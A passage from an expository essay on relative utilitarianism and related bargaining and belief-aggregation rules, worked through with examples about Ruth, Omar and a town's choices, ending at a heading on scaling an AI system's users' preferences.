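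Let *R*(*x*) be the sum of normalized utilities for *x*, and let *W*(*x*) be the sum of true welfare. Since each unit of normalized utility is worth between *m* and *km*, *W*(*x*) is at least *mR*(*x*) and at most *kmR*(*x*). If relative utilitarianism chooses *a*, while *b* has the highest true sum, then

*W*(*a*) ≥ *mR*(*a*) ≥ *mR*(*b*) ≥ *W*(*b*)/*k*.

The middle step holds because *a* has the highest normalized sum. The chosen option's true sum is therefore at least 1/*k* of the greatest possible true sum. If no one's range is more than twice anyone else's, that fraction is at least half.

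Relative utilitarianism can't guarantee more than a tenth of the maximum total utility when some people's ranges are ten times as large as others'. Suppose there are only two options, 101 people with a range of 1 prefer *a*, and 100 people with a range of 10 prefer *b*. Relative utilitarianism chooses *a* by 101 to 100. The true total is 101 for *a* and 1,000 for *b*, so society gets 10.1% of the maximum. With 1,001 people against 1,000, it gets 10.01%. If the groups are the same size, the options tie, and choosing *a* gives exactly a tenth.

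The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it measures welfare from an imaginary point at which everyone gets their worst option. In this example, *a* is the worse of the only two options, so society gets none of the possible improvement. The guarantee also becomes useless when stakes are very unequal. In the generator example, where *k* is 1,000, the television provides 0.2% of the greatest possible sum.

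But the rule can also do much better than the guarantee, because unequal ranges cause mistakes only when they are related to what people want. For *n* people, the true sum can be written as

*W*(*x*) = (average range) × *R*(*x*) + *n* × (covariance of ranges and scores for *x*).

The covariance is positive if people with wider ranges tend to give *x* higher scores, and negative if they tend to give it lower scores. If the covariance is the same for every option, relative utilitarianism selects the option with the highest true sum, however much the ranges differ.

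### Large populations

In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) shows that differences in stakes may average out in a large population. A planner wants to choose the option with the highest average welfare and knows everyone's normalized utilities but not their ranges. Pivato treats the ranges as independent random variables with the same expected value, which we can set to 1, and with variances below some number *σ*². As the population grows, it becomes almost certain that the relative utilitarian choice gives an average welfare within any given margin *δ* of the best possible.

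A rival option *b*'s true advantage per person over the relative utilitarian choice *a* is the average of *c*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ(*b*) − *v*ᵢ(*a*)). The expected value of this advantage can't be positive, because *a* has the highest normalized sum. Its variance is at most *σ*²/*n*, because the ranges are independent and each bracketed difference lies between −1 and 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its expected value, the chance that *b* is better by more than *δ* is at most *σ*²/(*nδ*²).

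Pivato shows that the chance of missing the best possible average by more than *δ* is below *q* once the population exceeds 8*σ*²/(*qδ*²). If *σ*² is 1, more than 320,000 people give a 99% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible average, which is 5% of the average person's range. A more general theorem also allows for errors in the planner's information about utilities, provided the errors are independent between people and average zero. In one of Pivato's examples, 600,000 people are then enough for a 99% chance of coming within about 1% of the total range of utilities.

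Pivato doesn't limit the number of options, but some limit is necessary. The argument above deals with one rival at a time, so the factor of 8 covers up to eight rivals. With vastly more options, the result can fail. Suppose a city has enough medicine for half its residents, and each way of distributing it is a separate option. Half the residents have a range of 0.1 and half have a range of 1.9. If everyone cares only about their own dose, all these options tie on the normalized scale. Picking one at random gives an average welfare of about 0.5, but giving the medicine to those who need it most gives 0.95. This average loss doesn't shrink as the city grows, so Pivato's result is reassuring when a city chooses a park for everyone, but not when it decides who gets scarce medicine.

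The results also depend on honest reports. Pivato cites work by Núñez and Laslier showing that strategic voters would give every option either 0 or 1, which turns relative utilitarianism into approval voting. The reports would then no longer show the relative strength of each person's preferences among the options, which is the kind of intensity the rule counts.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone's range has the same expected value. Pivato's general theorem doesn't need it, because a planner who knows that some people's ranges are wider on average can scale up their utilities. But a planner who does this is no longer using relative utilitarianism. Suppose 60% of a city's residents mildly prefer more street parking, with an average range of 0.5. The other 40% use wheelchairs or have small children and want wider sidewalks, with an average range of 1.75. The average range for the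 whole city is 1, as in Pivato's model. If these are the only two options, relative utilitarianism chooses parking by 60 to 40. Average welfare is 0.3 with parking and 0.7 with wider sidewalks, and adding more residents in the same proportions does not close the gap.

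## How is the rule related to bargaining solutions?

A town's residents have to live with whatever option the planner chooses, but anyone in a bargain can refuse, and then nobody gets a deal. Economists describe a bargaining problem by the combinations of utilities that the bargainers could reach together and the disagreement point, which is the utility each gets if the talks fail. They usually assume that the reachable combinations form a convex set, because people can agree on lotteries between deals. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one of the reachable combinations for every such problem.

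The disagreement point gives everyone's utility a natural zero, but not a unit. One way to get a unit is to divide each person's gain by the largest gain available to them. Let *d*ᵢ be person *i*'s utility at the disagreement point and *M*ᵢ their highest utility from any deal that nobody would refuse. The person's score for a deal *x* is then

*s*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ) / (*M*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

At the ideal point everyone would have a score of 1, which is usually impossible. The three best-known ways to choose a deal without comparing people's raw utilities are these:

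- The relative utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the scores. It amounts to scaling by the menu, with only acceptable deals on the menu.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same score and makes that score as high as possible. Howard Raiffa proposed it in the early 1950s, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky derived it from axioms in 1975.
- The Nash solution, which John Nash published in 1950, maximizes the product of everyone's gains. It doesn't need a unit, because tripling Omar's utilities triples every product and the same deal still wins.

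### Splitting a dollar

Peitler and Schlag compare the three solutions using the utilities *u*₁ = 1 − *a* and *u*₂ = *a*^(2/5), where both people get 0 if they disagree. We can think of *a* as Omar's share of a dollar he splits with Ruth. Ruth's utility, *u*₁, is proportional to her money. Omar, whose utility is *u*₂, is more cautious, and his first few cents matter most to him. Each would get a utility of 1 from the whole dollar, so their utilities are already scores.

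| Solution | Omar's cents | Ruth's score | Omar's score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | 22 | 0.78 | 0.54 | **1.326** | 0.425 |
| Nash | 29 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.320 | **0.433** |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.308 | 0.428 |

All three solutions give Omar less than half the dollar because he values 22 cents as much as a 54% chance of getting all of it. The relative utilitarian solution is the division at which another cent for Omar would raise his score by as much as it would lower Ruth's. His score is 0.11 lower than at the division that makes their scores equal, and hers is 0.13 higher.

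With two people, the Nash solution always lies between the highest-sum deal and the equal-score deal. Suppose Ruth has the higher score at the Nash point, as she does here. If a small change takes 1% off her score, it can't add more than 1% to Omar's, because the Nash point already has the highest product. But 1% of his score is less than 1% of hers, so the sum falls. Because the set is convex, the trade-off only gets worse as we move further in his favor. The highest sum therefore can't lie on Omar's side of the Nash point, while the equal-score deal must, because Ruth is ahead at the Nash point.

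Xi-Ren Cao connected the three solutions in 1982 by letting each person care about the other's score. Maximize the product of

*s*₁ + *β*(1 − *s*₂) and *s*₂ + *β*(1 − *s*₁)

over the efficient deals. If *β* is 0, this is the Nash solution. If *β* is −1, both factors equal *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1, so the highest sum wins. If *β* is 1, the product is 1 − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)², which is highest when the scores are equal.

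The Nash solution also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, but each person's weight is 1 divided by the gain they actually get, rather than 1 divided by the largest gain they could get, as in relative utilitarianism.

With more than two people, the frontier is no longer a curve, and the compromise between equality and total utility is harder to describe. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* considers the condition that, when new deals become possible, the sum of utilities must rise if the lowest utility falls, and the lowest utility must rise if the sum falls. Together with other standard axioms, this condition leads to the Nash solution for two people, but no solution satisfies all the axioms for three or more.

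### Distance from the ideal point

A person's shortfall, the amount they give up, is 1 minus their score. With *n* people, the scores add up to *n* minus the total shortfall, so the relative utilitarian solution minimizes the total shortfall from the ideal point. For two people, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution minimizes the largest shortfall, because any other deal leaves one of them with a lower score.

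In 1973, Po-Lung Yu proposed a family of "compromise solutions" that contains both. Each solution is the deal that minimizes the sum of the shortfalls, each raised to some power *p*. With *p* = 1 this is the relative utilitarian solution, and as *p* grows, the choice comes to depend only on the largest shortfall. With *p* = 2, the solution minimizes straight-line distance, which gives Omar 31 cents.

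*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) points out that Nash's axioms lead to different results when we apply them to sacrifices from the ideal instead of gains over no deal. Nalebuff weakens one of the axioms so that a solution can give the same result from both perspectives. With two people, any such solution lies between the deal with the highest sum of scores and the deal with equal scores.

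Requiring equal scores can be wasteful with three people. Suppose the town's plot stays empty unless Ruth, Omar and Pia agree on a building. Ruth only wants a library, Omar only wants a car park, and Pia would be equally happy with either. Whatever lottery they choose, Pia's score is the sum of Ruth's and Omar's, so all three scores are equal only if nothing gets built. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* proves that for more than two people, the solution isn't always efficient, and no efficient solution has all the other properties that characterize it for two. The relative utilitarian solution always results in a building here, since any lottery between the two buildings gives the highest possible total score, 2.

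### What happens when a deal becomes impossible

Nash derived his solution from four axioms. The deal must be efficient, symmetrical problems must have symmetrical solutions, and changing the units of utility must not change the deal. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the chosen deal stays chosen if other deals become impossible. Unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, it concerns what happens when options are removed and preferences stay the same.

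The other two solutions violate it because removing someone's best deal changes their scale. Suppose a new law prevents Omar from getting more than 50 cents of the dollar:

| Solution | Omar's cents without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | 22 | 34 |
| Nash | 29 | 29 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 25 |

None of the three solutions gave Omar more than 50 cents before the cap, so Nash's result stays the same. The relative utilitarian solution gives him more under the cap. His largest possible gain is smaller, so the rule divides his gains by a smaller number and each cent he gets counts for more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him less, because it gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and his is now smaller.

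Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. In one version, if new deals raise the most that one person could get and leave everyone else's maximum the same, that person must not end up worse off. Relative utilitarianism violates this axiom, since lifting the cap costs Omar 12 cents. Omar would therefore have a reason to ask for the cap. This is a serious defect in a rule for negotiators, who can often make promises or sign contracts that limit what they may accept.

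However, monotonicity is less obviously fair than it sounds. Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, reports John Roemer's criticism that monotonicity seems attractive when we imagine more money to share, but the set of reachable utilities can also grow because people's preferences have changed. Requiring that nobody's utility go down then makes little sense, because the utilities before and after the change measure different preferences.

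### Agreeing before or after the facts are known

Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, replaces Nash's independence axiom with weak linearity and keeps the other three. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all four of the resulting axioms. Linearity conditions concern lotteries over future bargaining problems, and the dollar example shows why these conditions favor adding up scores.

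Suppose a coin flip next month will decide whether Ruth or Omar is short of money. Whoever is short will have Omar's utility function from the example, and the other will have Ruth's. They have to agree now on how to split the dollar after the flip. Under the relative utilitarian solution, each has an even chance of a utility of 0.78 or 0.54, for an expected utility of 0.663. Each person's expected utility is 0.660 under the Nash solution and 0.654 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both would therefore choose the relative utilitarian solution in advance, although whoever turns out to be short of money will regret it.

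Pivato generalizes this case. A person expects to be in many bargains and is equally likely to have each role, such as landlord or tenant. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, who had to pretend not to know who they were, this person really doesn't know which roles they will have. If utilities had meaningful units, the person would want every bargain to maximize the plain sum of the bargainers' utilities. Among solutions that don't depend on units, the relative utilitarian one gives the person the highest expected utility. Everyone in the same position would reach the same conclusion, even if they expected different bargains.

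The theorem requires that the amount at stake in a bargain be independent of the bargain's other features, and that the average stakes be the same for every role. If tenants usually have more to lose than landlords, a person who could be either would prefer a weighted sum that favors tenants. Pivato's result about large populations relied on a similar assumption about average ranges, and it is no safer here. People must also commit in advance, because once they know their role, many would do better under another solution.

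Pivato's other optimality result concerns an arbitrator who finds all dictatorships equally bad. Its proof shows how that judgment can rank ordinary compromises. In the dollar example, giving everything to Ruth or to Omar produces a total score of 1. A lottery with a 50% chance of the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal and a dictatorship otherwise has a total of 1.154. A lottery with only a 47% chance of the relative utilitarian deal has the same total, and with the right mixture of dictators it also gives each person the same score as the first lottery. Since a smaller chance of the relative utilitarian deal does as much good as a larger chance of the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, it can't be the worse deal. The same comparison works against any rival with a lower sum of scores.

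### Deals that someone would refuse

Peitler and Schlag point out that the axiomatic results don't all concern the same solution. Pivato looks for each person's best outcome only among deals that everyone would accept, as they do. Cao and Baris look for it among all possible outcomes. This makes no difference if no outcome is worse for anyone than disagreement, but otherwise it can matter a great deal. Suppose Ruth and Omar are discussing a plot that will stay empty if they can't agree:

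| Option | Ruth's gain | Omar's gain | Sum, best acceptable gain = 1 | Sum, best possible gain = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Playground | 1 | 0.8 | **1.3** | 0.9 |
| Market | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Nightclub | 10 | −8 | refused | −7 |

Omar would never accept the nightclub. If it still sets the top of Ruth's scale, the playground counts for only 0.1 to her, and she gets nothing from the deal. It seems unfair for her to lose the playground because she would have enjoyed something she was never going to get.

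The same choice arises for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but there the nightclub helps Ruth. With lotteries between the playground and the market, including the nightclub raises her gain from about 1.2 to 1.8. An impossible wish shouldn't strengthen her claim either. Considering only acceptable deals avoids both results, and the Nash solution avoids them without needing an ideal point.

### Should society prefer a coin flip?

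The solutions also differ when only one person can get what they want. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want a concert ticket, and each has a score of 1 with the ticket and 0 without it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select a coin toss, which gives each an expected score of 0.5. Under relative utilitarianism, giving the ticket to Ruth, giving it to Omar and tossing a coin are equally good, because each option has a total of 1.

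Peitler and Schlag use such a case to show that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for society. Society prefers the coin toss to giving either person the ticket outright. The toss differs from giving Ruth the ticket only when the coin favors Omar, so by independence society must prefer giving the ticket to Omar over giving it to Ruth. By the same reasoning, its preference for the toss over giving Omar the ticket means it must prefer giving the ticket to Ruth over giving it to Omar, which is a contradiction.

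Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, shows that the relative utilitarian solution is the only one that satisfies two axioms about randomization together with other standard axioms. The two axioms require that randomizing between actions never makes the group strictly better or strictly worse off.

The economist Peter Diamond had already rejected that requirement in 1967, in a reply to Harsanyi. Diamond thought that tossing a coin is better than giving the prize to one person outright, because a toss gives everyone a fair chance. Many people would agree that this is a good reason for society to violate independence, but relative utilitarianism can't fully accommodate that view. It allows a coin toss only when the totals are exactly equal. If Omar got a score of 0.01 from hearing Ruth describe the concert, and Ruth got nothing from hearing him describe it, the rule would require giving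 her the ticket without a toss.

A defender can ask what society should do after Ruth wins the toss. If giving her the ticket was unfair before, the same preference for a toss seems to require another one, and then another. Someone who agrees with Diamond can answer that winning a fair toss is a different outcome from simply being handed the ticket. That answer is plausible, and it removes the conflict with independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two original outcomes. But relative utilitarianism would then count the fairness of the procedure only if Ruth and Omar cared about it. If they care only about the ticket, someone who believes in fair chances still has to reject the rule or add a separate fairness requirement.

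### Protecting the lowest score

Sprumont agrees with Diamond and gives up von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences for society, though not for individuals. Sprumont's rule, relative egalitarianism, measures everyone's utility on the usual zero-one scale and compares options by their lowest score. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, and so on. In the building example where Kalai–Smorodinsky failed, the rule selects a coin toss between the library and the car park, which gives Ruth and Omar 0.5 each and Pia 1.

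In the original town, where the park is worth 0.6 to Ruth and 0.5 to Omar, relative utilitarianism selects the park. Relative egalitarianism selects a lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of the car park and a 10 in 11 chance of the park. The lottery gives both people a score of about 0.545 but lowers the total from 1.1 to about 1.09.

Sprumont derives the rule from five axioms. Relative utilitarianism satisfies four of them: the Pareto principle, anonymity, separability, and a condition that new options don't matter unless they are better than someone's best or worse than someone's worst. This last condition leads to the zero-one scale in Sprumont's proof. Sprumont finds no compelling ethical reason for it and defends it mainly as convenient.

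The two rules differ on the fifth axiom, Preference for Compromise. Suppose people disagree about which of two options is better, and no one is indifferent. If a third option is better for each person than the one they like less, and no better than the one they like more, then society must rank it at least as high as whichever of the two it ranks lower. This covers far more than Diamond's coin toss. If Ruth's and Omar's scores are 1 and 0 for one option and 0 and 1 for the other, a third option that gives each of them 0.01 counts as a compromise. Society then can't rank it below both of the others, even though moving to it from either one lowers one person's score by 0.99 and raises the other's by only 0.01. Sprumont acknowledges that the axiom favors even very poor compromises.

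Relative egalitarianism doesn't solve the problem of unequal stakes either. In Ruth, Pia and Omar's choice between the television and Omar's ventilator, each option gives someone a score of 0. The second-lowest score is 1 with the television and 0 with the ventilator, so the rule ranks the television higher. If lotteries are allowed, the rule selects each option with 50% probability, which leaves Omar with a 50% chance of dying.

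### Compromise without contact

Researchers studying evidential cooperation in large worlds have to choose a utility scale for agents who can never meet. The idea is that a big enough universe contains distant agents who reason much as we do but want different things. We can't communicate with them, but our own decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. Each agent could then do some good by the others' standards, and everyone might benefit. But they all need to arrive at the same compromise independently.

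*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows why a common scale matters. If each agent's utility is the sum of what every agent contributes to it, and the possible trade-offs vary smoothly, then an efficient compromise requires everyone to maximize the same weighted sum of utilities. If two agents used different weights, one agent could give up a little of the first goal for a lot of the second while the other agent did the reverse, and both goals would be better achieved.

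Caspar Oesterheld had suggested in 2017 that agents could set the weights by giving everyone's utilities the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than no cooperation. In the example, two agents each have two possible actions:

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first changes action | −1 | 3 |
| Only the second changes action | −3 | −1 |
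| Both change action | −4 | 2 |

Both agents' utilities have the same variance, so the equal-variance rule selects the second row, where the first agent loses 1. A zero-one scale over all four outcomes would select it too, because both ranges are 4. An agent who foresees such a loss has no reason to take part. A bargaining solution limited to acceptable deals would leave things as they are.

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing a deal directly and prefers the Nash solution. It follows from simple axioms that distant agents might also discover, and it emerges from models in which bargainers take turns making offers. Treutlein objects that Kalai–Smorodinsky ignores how many agents share a goal. Suppose two agents share a goal, a third has a different one, and they have one unit of surplus to divide between the two goals. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to each goal. The Nash solution gives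 two-thirds to the shared goal, in proportion to its supporters. The relative utilitarian solution gives the shared goal everything, because each unit spent there raises two agents' scores instead of one. A minority would then gain nothing from cooperating, which is a strong reason to prefer the Nash solution when agents join voluntarily.

The choice of solution sometimes hardly matters. In Treutlein's main example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Spending on Alice's goals has constant returns, but spending on Bob's has diminishing returns in each place, so it is worthwhile for both of them to spend a little on his. Each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and about 1.82 under the relative utilitarian solution.

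All three solutions also need a disagreement point, and it is unclear what that point is when nobody negotiates. It could be what happens if everyone pursues only their own goals, or what happens if they choose actions that would strengthen their position in a negotiation. Treutlein leaves the question open. If the disagreement point is the first of these, three or more agents may have no stable agreement, because two of them can sometimes do better by cooperating in a way that harms the third.

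## What if people also disagree about probabilities?

Every rule so far assumes that people agree about the chances. When Ruth and Omar toss a coin for a concert ticket, both accept that each has a 50% chance of winning. But people who want different things often also disagree about what will happen.

Suppose the town can build the park itself or hand the empty plot to a developer, who will build a library if a government grant comes through and a car park if it doesn't. Ruth is 90% sure of the grant, and Omar thinks the chance is 20%. Because they don't agree on the probability, the developer's offer isn't a lottery in the earlier sense. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty, it is an act, a plan that assigns an outcome to each way the world could turn out. Savage showed that if a person's preferences between acts meet certain conditions, they reveal the person's probabilities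 as well as their utilities. For example, Ruth is indifferent between a prize she wins if the grant comes through and a 90% chance of the same prize in an ordinary lottery.

Ruth values the developer's offer at 0.9 and the park at 0.6. Omar, who expects a car park, values the offer at 0.8 and the park at 0.5. Both prefer the developer's offer, so by the Pareto condition society should too.

Yet their reasons are incompatible, and one of them will be badly disappointed. If they agreed on any probability between 50% and 60%, both would prefer the park. No shared probability would make both prefer the developer, because Ruth would need it to be above 60% and Omar would need it to be below 50%. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some hope it will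 end the old way of life, and the rest are sure it won't. Mongin argues that a planner needs a reason to build the bridge beyond the bare fact that people want it, and that the people's own reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the unanimous preference for it isn't enough to establish that.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen can fight or call it off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his probability of winning is above five-sixths. If both are that confident, they agree to fight, though at least one of them must be wrong about his chances.

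### Why Pareto conflicts with a single social belief

Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is unavoidable if society, like each person, has to satisfy Savage's conditions. To see why, suppose there is one prize that only Ruth cares about and another that only Omar cares about. Society can give Ruth her prize either if the grant comes through or if it fails. She prefers the first and Omar doesn't mind, so by strong Pareto society prefers the first as well. Its probability for the grant must therefore be above 50%. Omar would rather get his prize if the grant fails, so by the same reasoning society's probability must be below 50%, which is a contradiction.

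Even a small disagreement leads to a contradiction. If Ruth's probability were 61% and Omar's 60%, we could compare each bet with a lottery that has a known 60.5% chance of the prize. With weak Pareto, the result is some form of dictatorship instead of a contradiction. As Brandl summarizes the theorem, society has to share one person's preferences unless everyone has the same beliefs or everyone has the same tastes.

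Allowing people to be vague about probabilities only partly solves the problem. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes an earlier result for people who each have a range of probabilities. If Ruth's range for an event is 50% to 95% and Omar's is 20% to 60%, society can respect both by using only probabilities in the overlap, from 50% to 60%. But if people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, Nakamura shows that society must ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible.

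### Averaging the beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a single social belief and weaken the Pareto condition. If everyone is indifferent between two acts, society has to be indifferent too only when everyone agrees on how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. Such acts work like ordinary lotteries, so by Harsanyi's theorem society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities. More surprisingly, society's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

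To see why, suppose everyone considers an event 50% likely. Everyone is then indifferent between getting the park if it happens and the library if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. Society must be indifferent too, so unless it ranks the two buildings equally, it also considers the event 50% likely. Now suppose Ruth thinks that the grant and a dry summer are both 90% likely, and Omar thinks that both are 20% likely. Consider the event that either a fair coin lands heads and the grant comes through, or the coin lands tails and the summer isn't dry. Ruth's probability for this is half of 90% plus half of 10%, and Omar's is half of 20% plus half of 80%. Both are 50%, so society's must be as well, which is possible only if society finds the grant and the dry summer equally likely. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on people's probabilities for it. Similar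 mixtures show that the dependence is linear, with weights that add up to 1.

As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights are not determined, and some can be negative. Brandl points out that with at least as many people as outcomes, almost any social utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, so the result may rule out nothing. Brandl determines both sets of weights by comparing profiles, as Dhillon and Mertens did for lotteries.

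Four of Brandl's six axioms carry over from the case where everyone agrees about probabilities: individualism, anonymity, continuity, and a version of independence of redundant alternatives for acts. Another axiom, no belief imposition, prevents someone who starts to care about the outcome from replacing society's belief with their own. Brandl doesn't know whether the theorem needs it.

Restricted monotonicity is the axiom that avoids Mongin's impossibility. Suppose Omar doesn't yet care about the plot, and society shares Ruth's preferences. Ruth now thinks the grant is 60% likely, so she and society are indifferent between the developer and the park. Then Omar acquires his usual tastes. If he also thinks the grant is 60% likely, he prefers the park, and the axiom requires society to prefer it too. If he thinks the grant is 20% likely, he prefers the developer, but the axiom doesn't require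 society to follow him. The axiom applies only when the newcomer assigns each outcome of the two acts the same probability as society previously did.

Together, the six axioms imply that society's probability for every event is the average of the probabilities held by the people who care about the outcome at all. Society's utility is the sum of those people's zero-one utilities, scaled over outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover groups of two, but we can still apply its rule to Ruth and Omar, whose average probability for the grant is 55%.

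| | Ruth | Omar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Developer, using the average belief | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Developer, using each person's own belief | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Brandl's rule chooses the park, although both people prefer the developer. At 55%, both would prefer the park too, so the rule overrides their choice while respecting their tastes. The rule also calls off the duel, although both men prefer to fight. On the zero-one scale, calling it off is worth about 0.83 to each man, for a total of 1.67. If each is 90% sure of winning, averaging their beliefs gives each an even chance, so fighting totals only 1.

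### Keeping Pareto

The last row of the table uses the alternative that Sprumont characterized in 2019, which adds up each person's expected zero-one utility, calculated with that person's own probabilities. Under this rule, the developer wins by 1.7 to 1.1, and the duel goes ahead by 1.8 to 1.67.

Sprumont's axioms include the full Pareto condition and Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some event, that result doesn't affect how they compare. The ranking of outcomes that are certain can't depend on anyone's beliefs, and new outcomes matter only if they extend someone's utility range. With continuity and anonymity, these conditions lead to the equally weighted sum.

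Society loses a coherent view of how likely things are. It would rather bet on the grant when Ruth's prize is at stake, and against it when Omar's is. This violates another of Savage's conditions, that the choice of event to bet on shouldn't depend on the prize. The rule also favors gambling between people who disagree. If Ruth and Omar bet money on the grant, both expect to gain, so the bet raises the sum unless they are very averse to risk. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that someone is mistaken. They would have society follow a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone, and no shared belief could justify the developer's offer.

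Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, gives a reason to keep Pareto anyway. In Savage's theory, a probability is a weight that we infer from choices, and it may reflect more than a judgment about what is likely. A man whose wife is gravely ill may expect her to die, yet choose as if her death were unlikely because nothing he could win would please him without her. He isn't mistaken, so society has no error to correct. Sprumont accepts that Pareto is a problem when people really differ about what is likely. Ruth and Omar differ in this way about the grant, so I think averaging gives the better answer there.

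### Which outcomes set the scale?

Sprumont's theory scales utilities over a reference set of relevant outcomes, and the 2018 article shows that changing this set can change how options rank. Suppose Ruth and Omar have different diseases, and each values no treatment at 0, a good treatment at 0.5 and an excellent one at 1. A good treatment for Ruth alone then ties with a good treatment for Omar alone. If researchers find that an excellent treatment for Omar's disease is impossible, a good one becomes his best relevant outcome and counts as 1, so treating Omar now ranks higher. To solve this, Sprumont multiplies together people's expected gains over their own worst outcomes in that article. The ranking then no longer depends on people's best outcomes, but it still depends on their worst, and the rule violates the sure-thing principle.

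Peitler and Schlag criticize Sprumont's 2019 theory for letting the planner supply the reference set, which none of the theory's axioms determines. They add that the set can't be the menu, because a menu contains acts and the reference set contains outcomes. The set could instead contain every outcome that some act on the menu might produce, but then a one-in-a-million chance of a waste depot would stretch Omar's scale as much as the certainty of one.

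This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't favor Brandl's theory, which also starts from a given set of outcomes and keeps it fixed. Brandl accepts that the case for constant weights loses its appeal when the set changes from one decision to the next.

### Should everyone's beliefs count equally?

Under Brandl's rule, anonymity gives equal weight to people's beliefs as well as their utilities. Equal weight for utilities is a claim about fairness, but the aim with beliefs is to be right. Suppose Ruth, a hydrologist, puts the risk that the plot will flood at 90%, and Omar guesses 20%. If the town averages these to 55%, it may build something that both of them will regret.

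Giving each person's estimate equal weight makes this worse. If nine of Omar's friends got the same 20% from the same newspaper article, the average would drop to about 26%. Each friend has a separate interest in the plot, but their estimates add no evidence because they all come from one source. A retired engineer who doesn't care what happens to the plot would have no influence on the average, because the preferences of someone who is indifferent among all acts don't reveal any probabilities.

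Forecasting researchers don't usually treat equal weights as a matter of principle. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that it is natural to give more weight to better-informed or more reliable experts. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) criticizes majority voting for ignoring such differences, and proposes weighting people by their performance in an assessment, with a limit on each person's influence.

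Brandl's theorem allows for some of this. Without anonymity, each person has one fixed weight for beliefs and another for utilities, and the two can differ. Ruth's flood estimate could count nine times as much as Omar's, which gives a combined estimate of 83%, while their utilities still count equally. But the weights are the same for every event, so Ruth's estimate of whether the grant will come through would also count nine times as much as Omar's.

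Averaging can also go wrong when people are equally well informed but know different things. In an example of Brandl's, two people bet on a race between three horses that seem evenly matched. One privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a 50% chance of winning, so the average is also 50%, but together they know enough to be certain that it will win.

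Franz Dietrich has proposed geometric averaging, which multiplies people's probabilities for each possibility, takes the appropriate root (the square root for two people) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Horse 3 then gets 100%, because it is the only horse that neither person has ruled out. This method also has the advantage that it doesn't matter whether we average before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose Ruth and Omar both see a report that is twice as likely if the plot will flood as if it won't. Geometric averaging gives a 75% chance of flooding either way, while ordinary averaging gives 71% if we average before and 64% if we average after.

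Even so, no fixed formula can replace asking people what they know. In a case that Mongin uses, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other also drew white, and so only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both kinds of average are 10%. But a planner who knows the setup can work out from these low estimates that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

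Brandl replies that the problem disappears if people are able and willing to share their information, and that some disagreements don't come from different information. The duelists might know the same facts and still both expect to win. In such cases equal weights are a reasonable default, especially if people can't agree on who the expert is, since a planner who chose the experts could often determine the result.

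Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that forming a collective belief is an epistemic problem, separate from the ethical problem of choosing a welfare function, so one theorem needn't solve both. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, however much they disagree about other things. For example, Ruth and Omar may expect very different amounts of rain, but both will think that a distant decimal digit of the exact amount is about as likely to be odd as even. The result doesn't restrict society's beliefs or determine the weights on utilities. A town could therefore set those weights by zero-one scaling and still rely on its hydrologist's estimate of flood risk.

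## Which options should an AI system use to scale its users' preferences?

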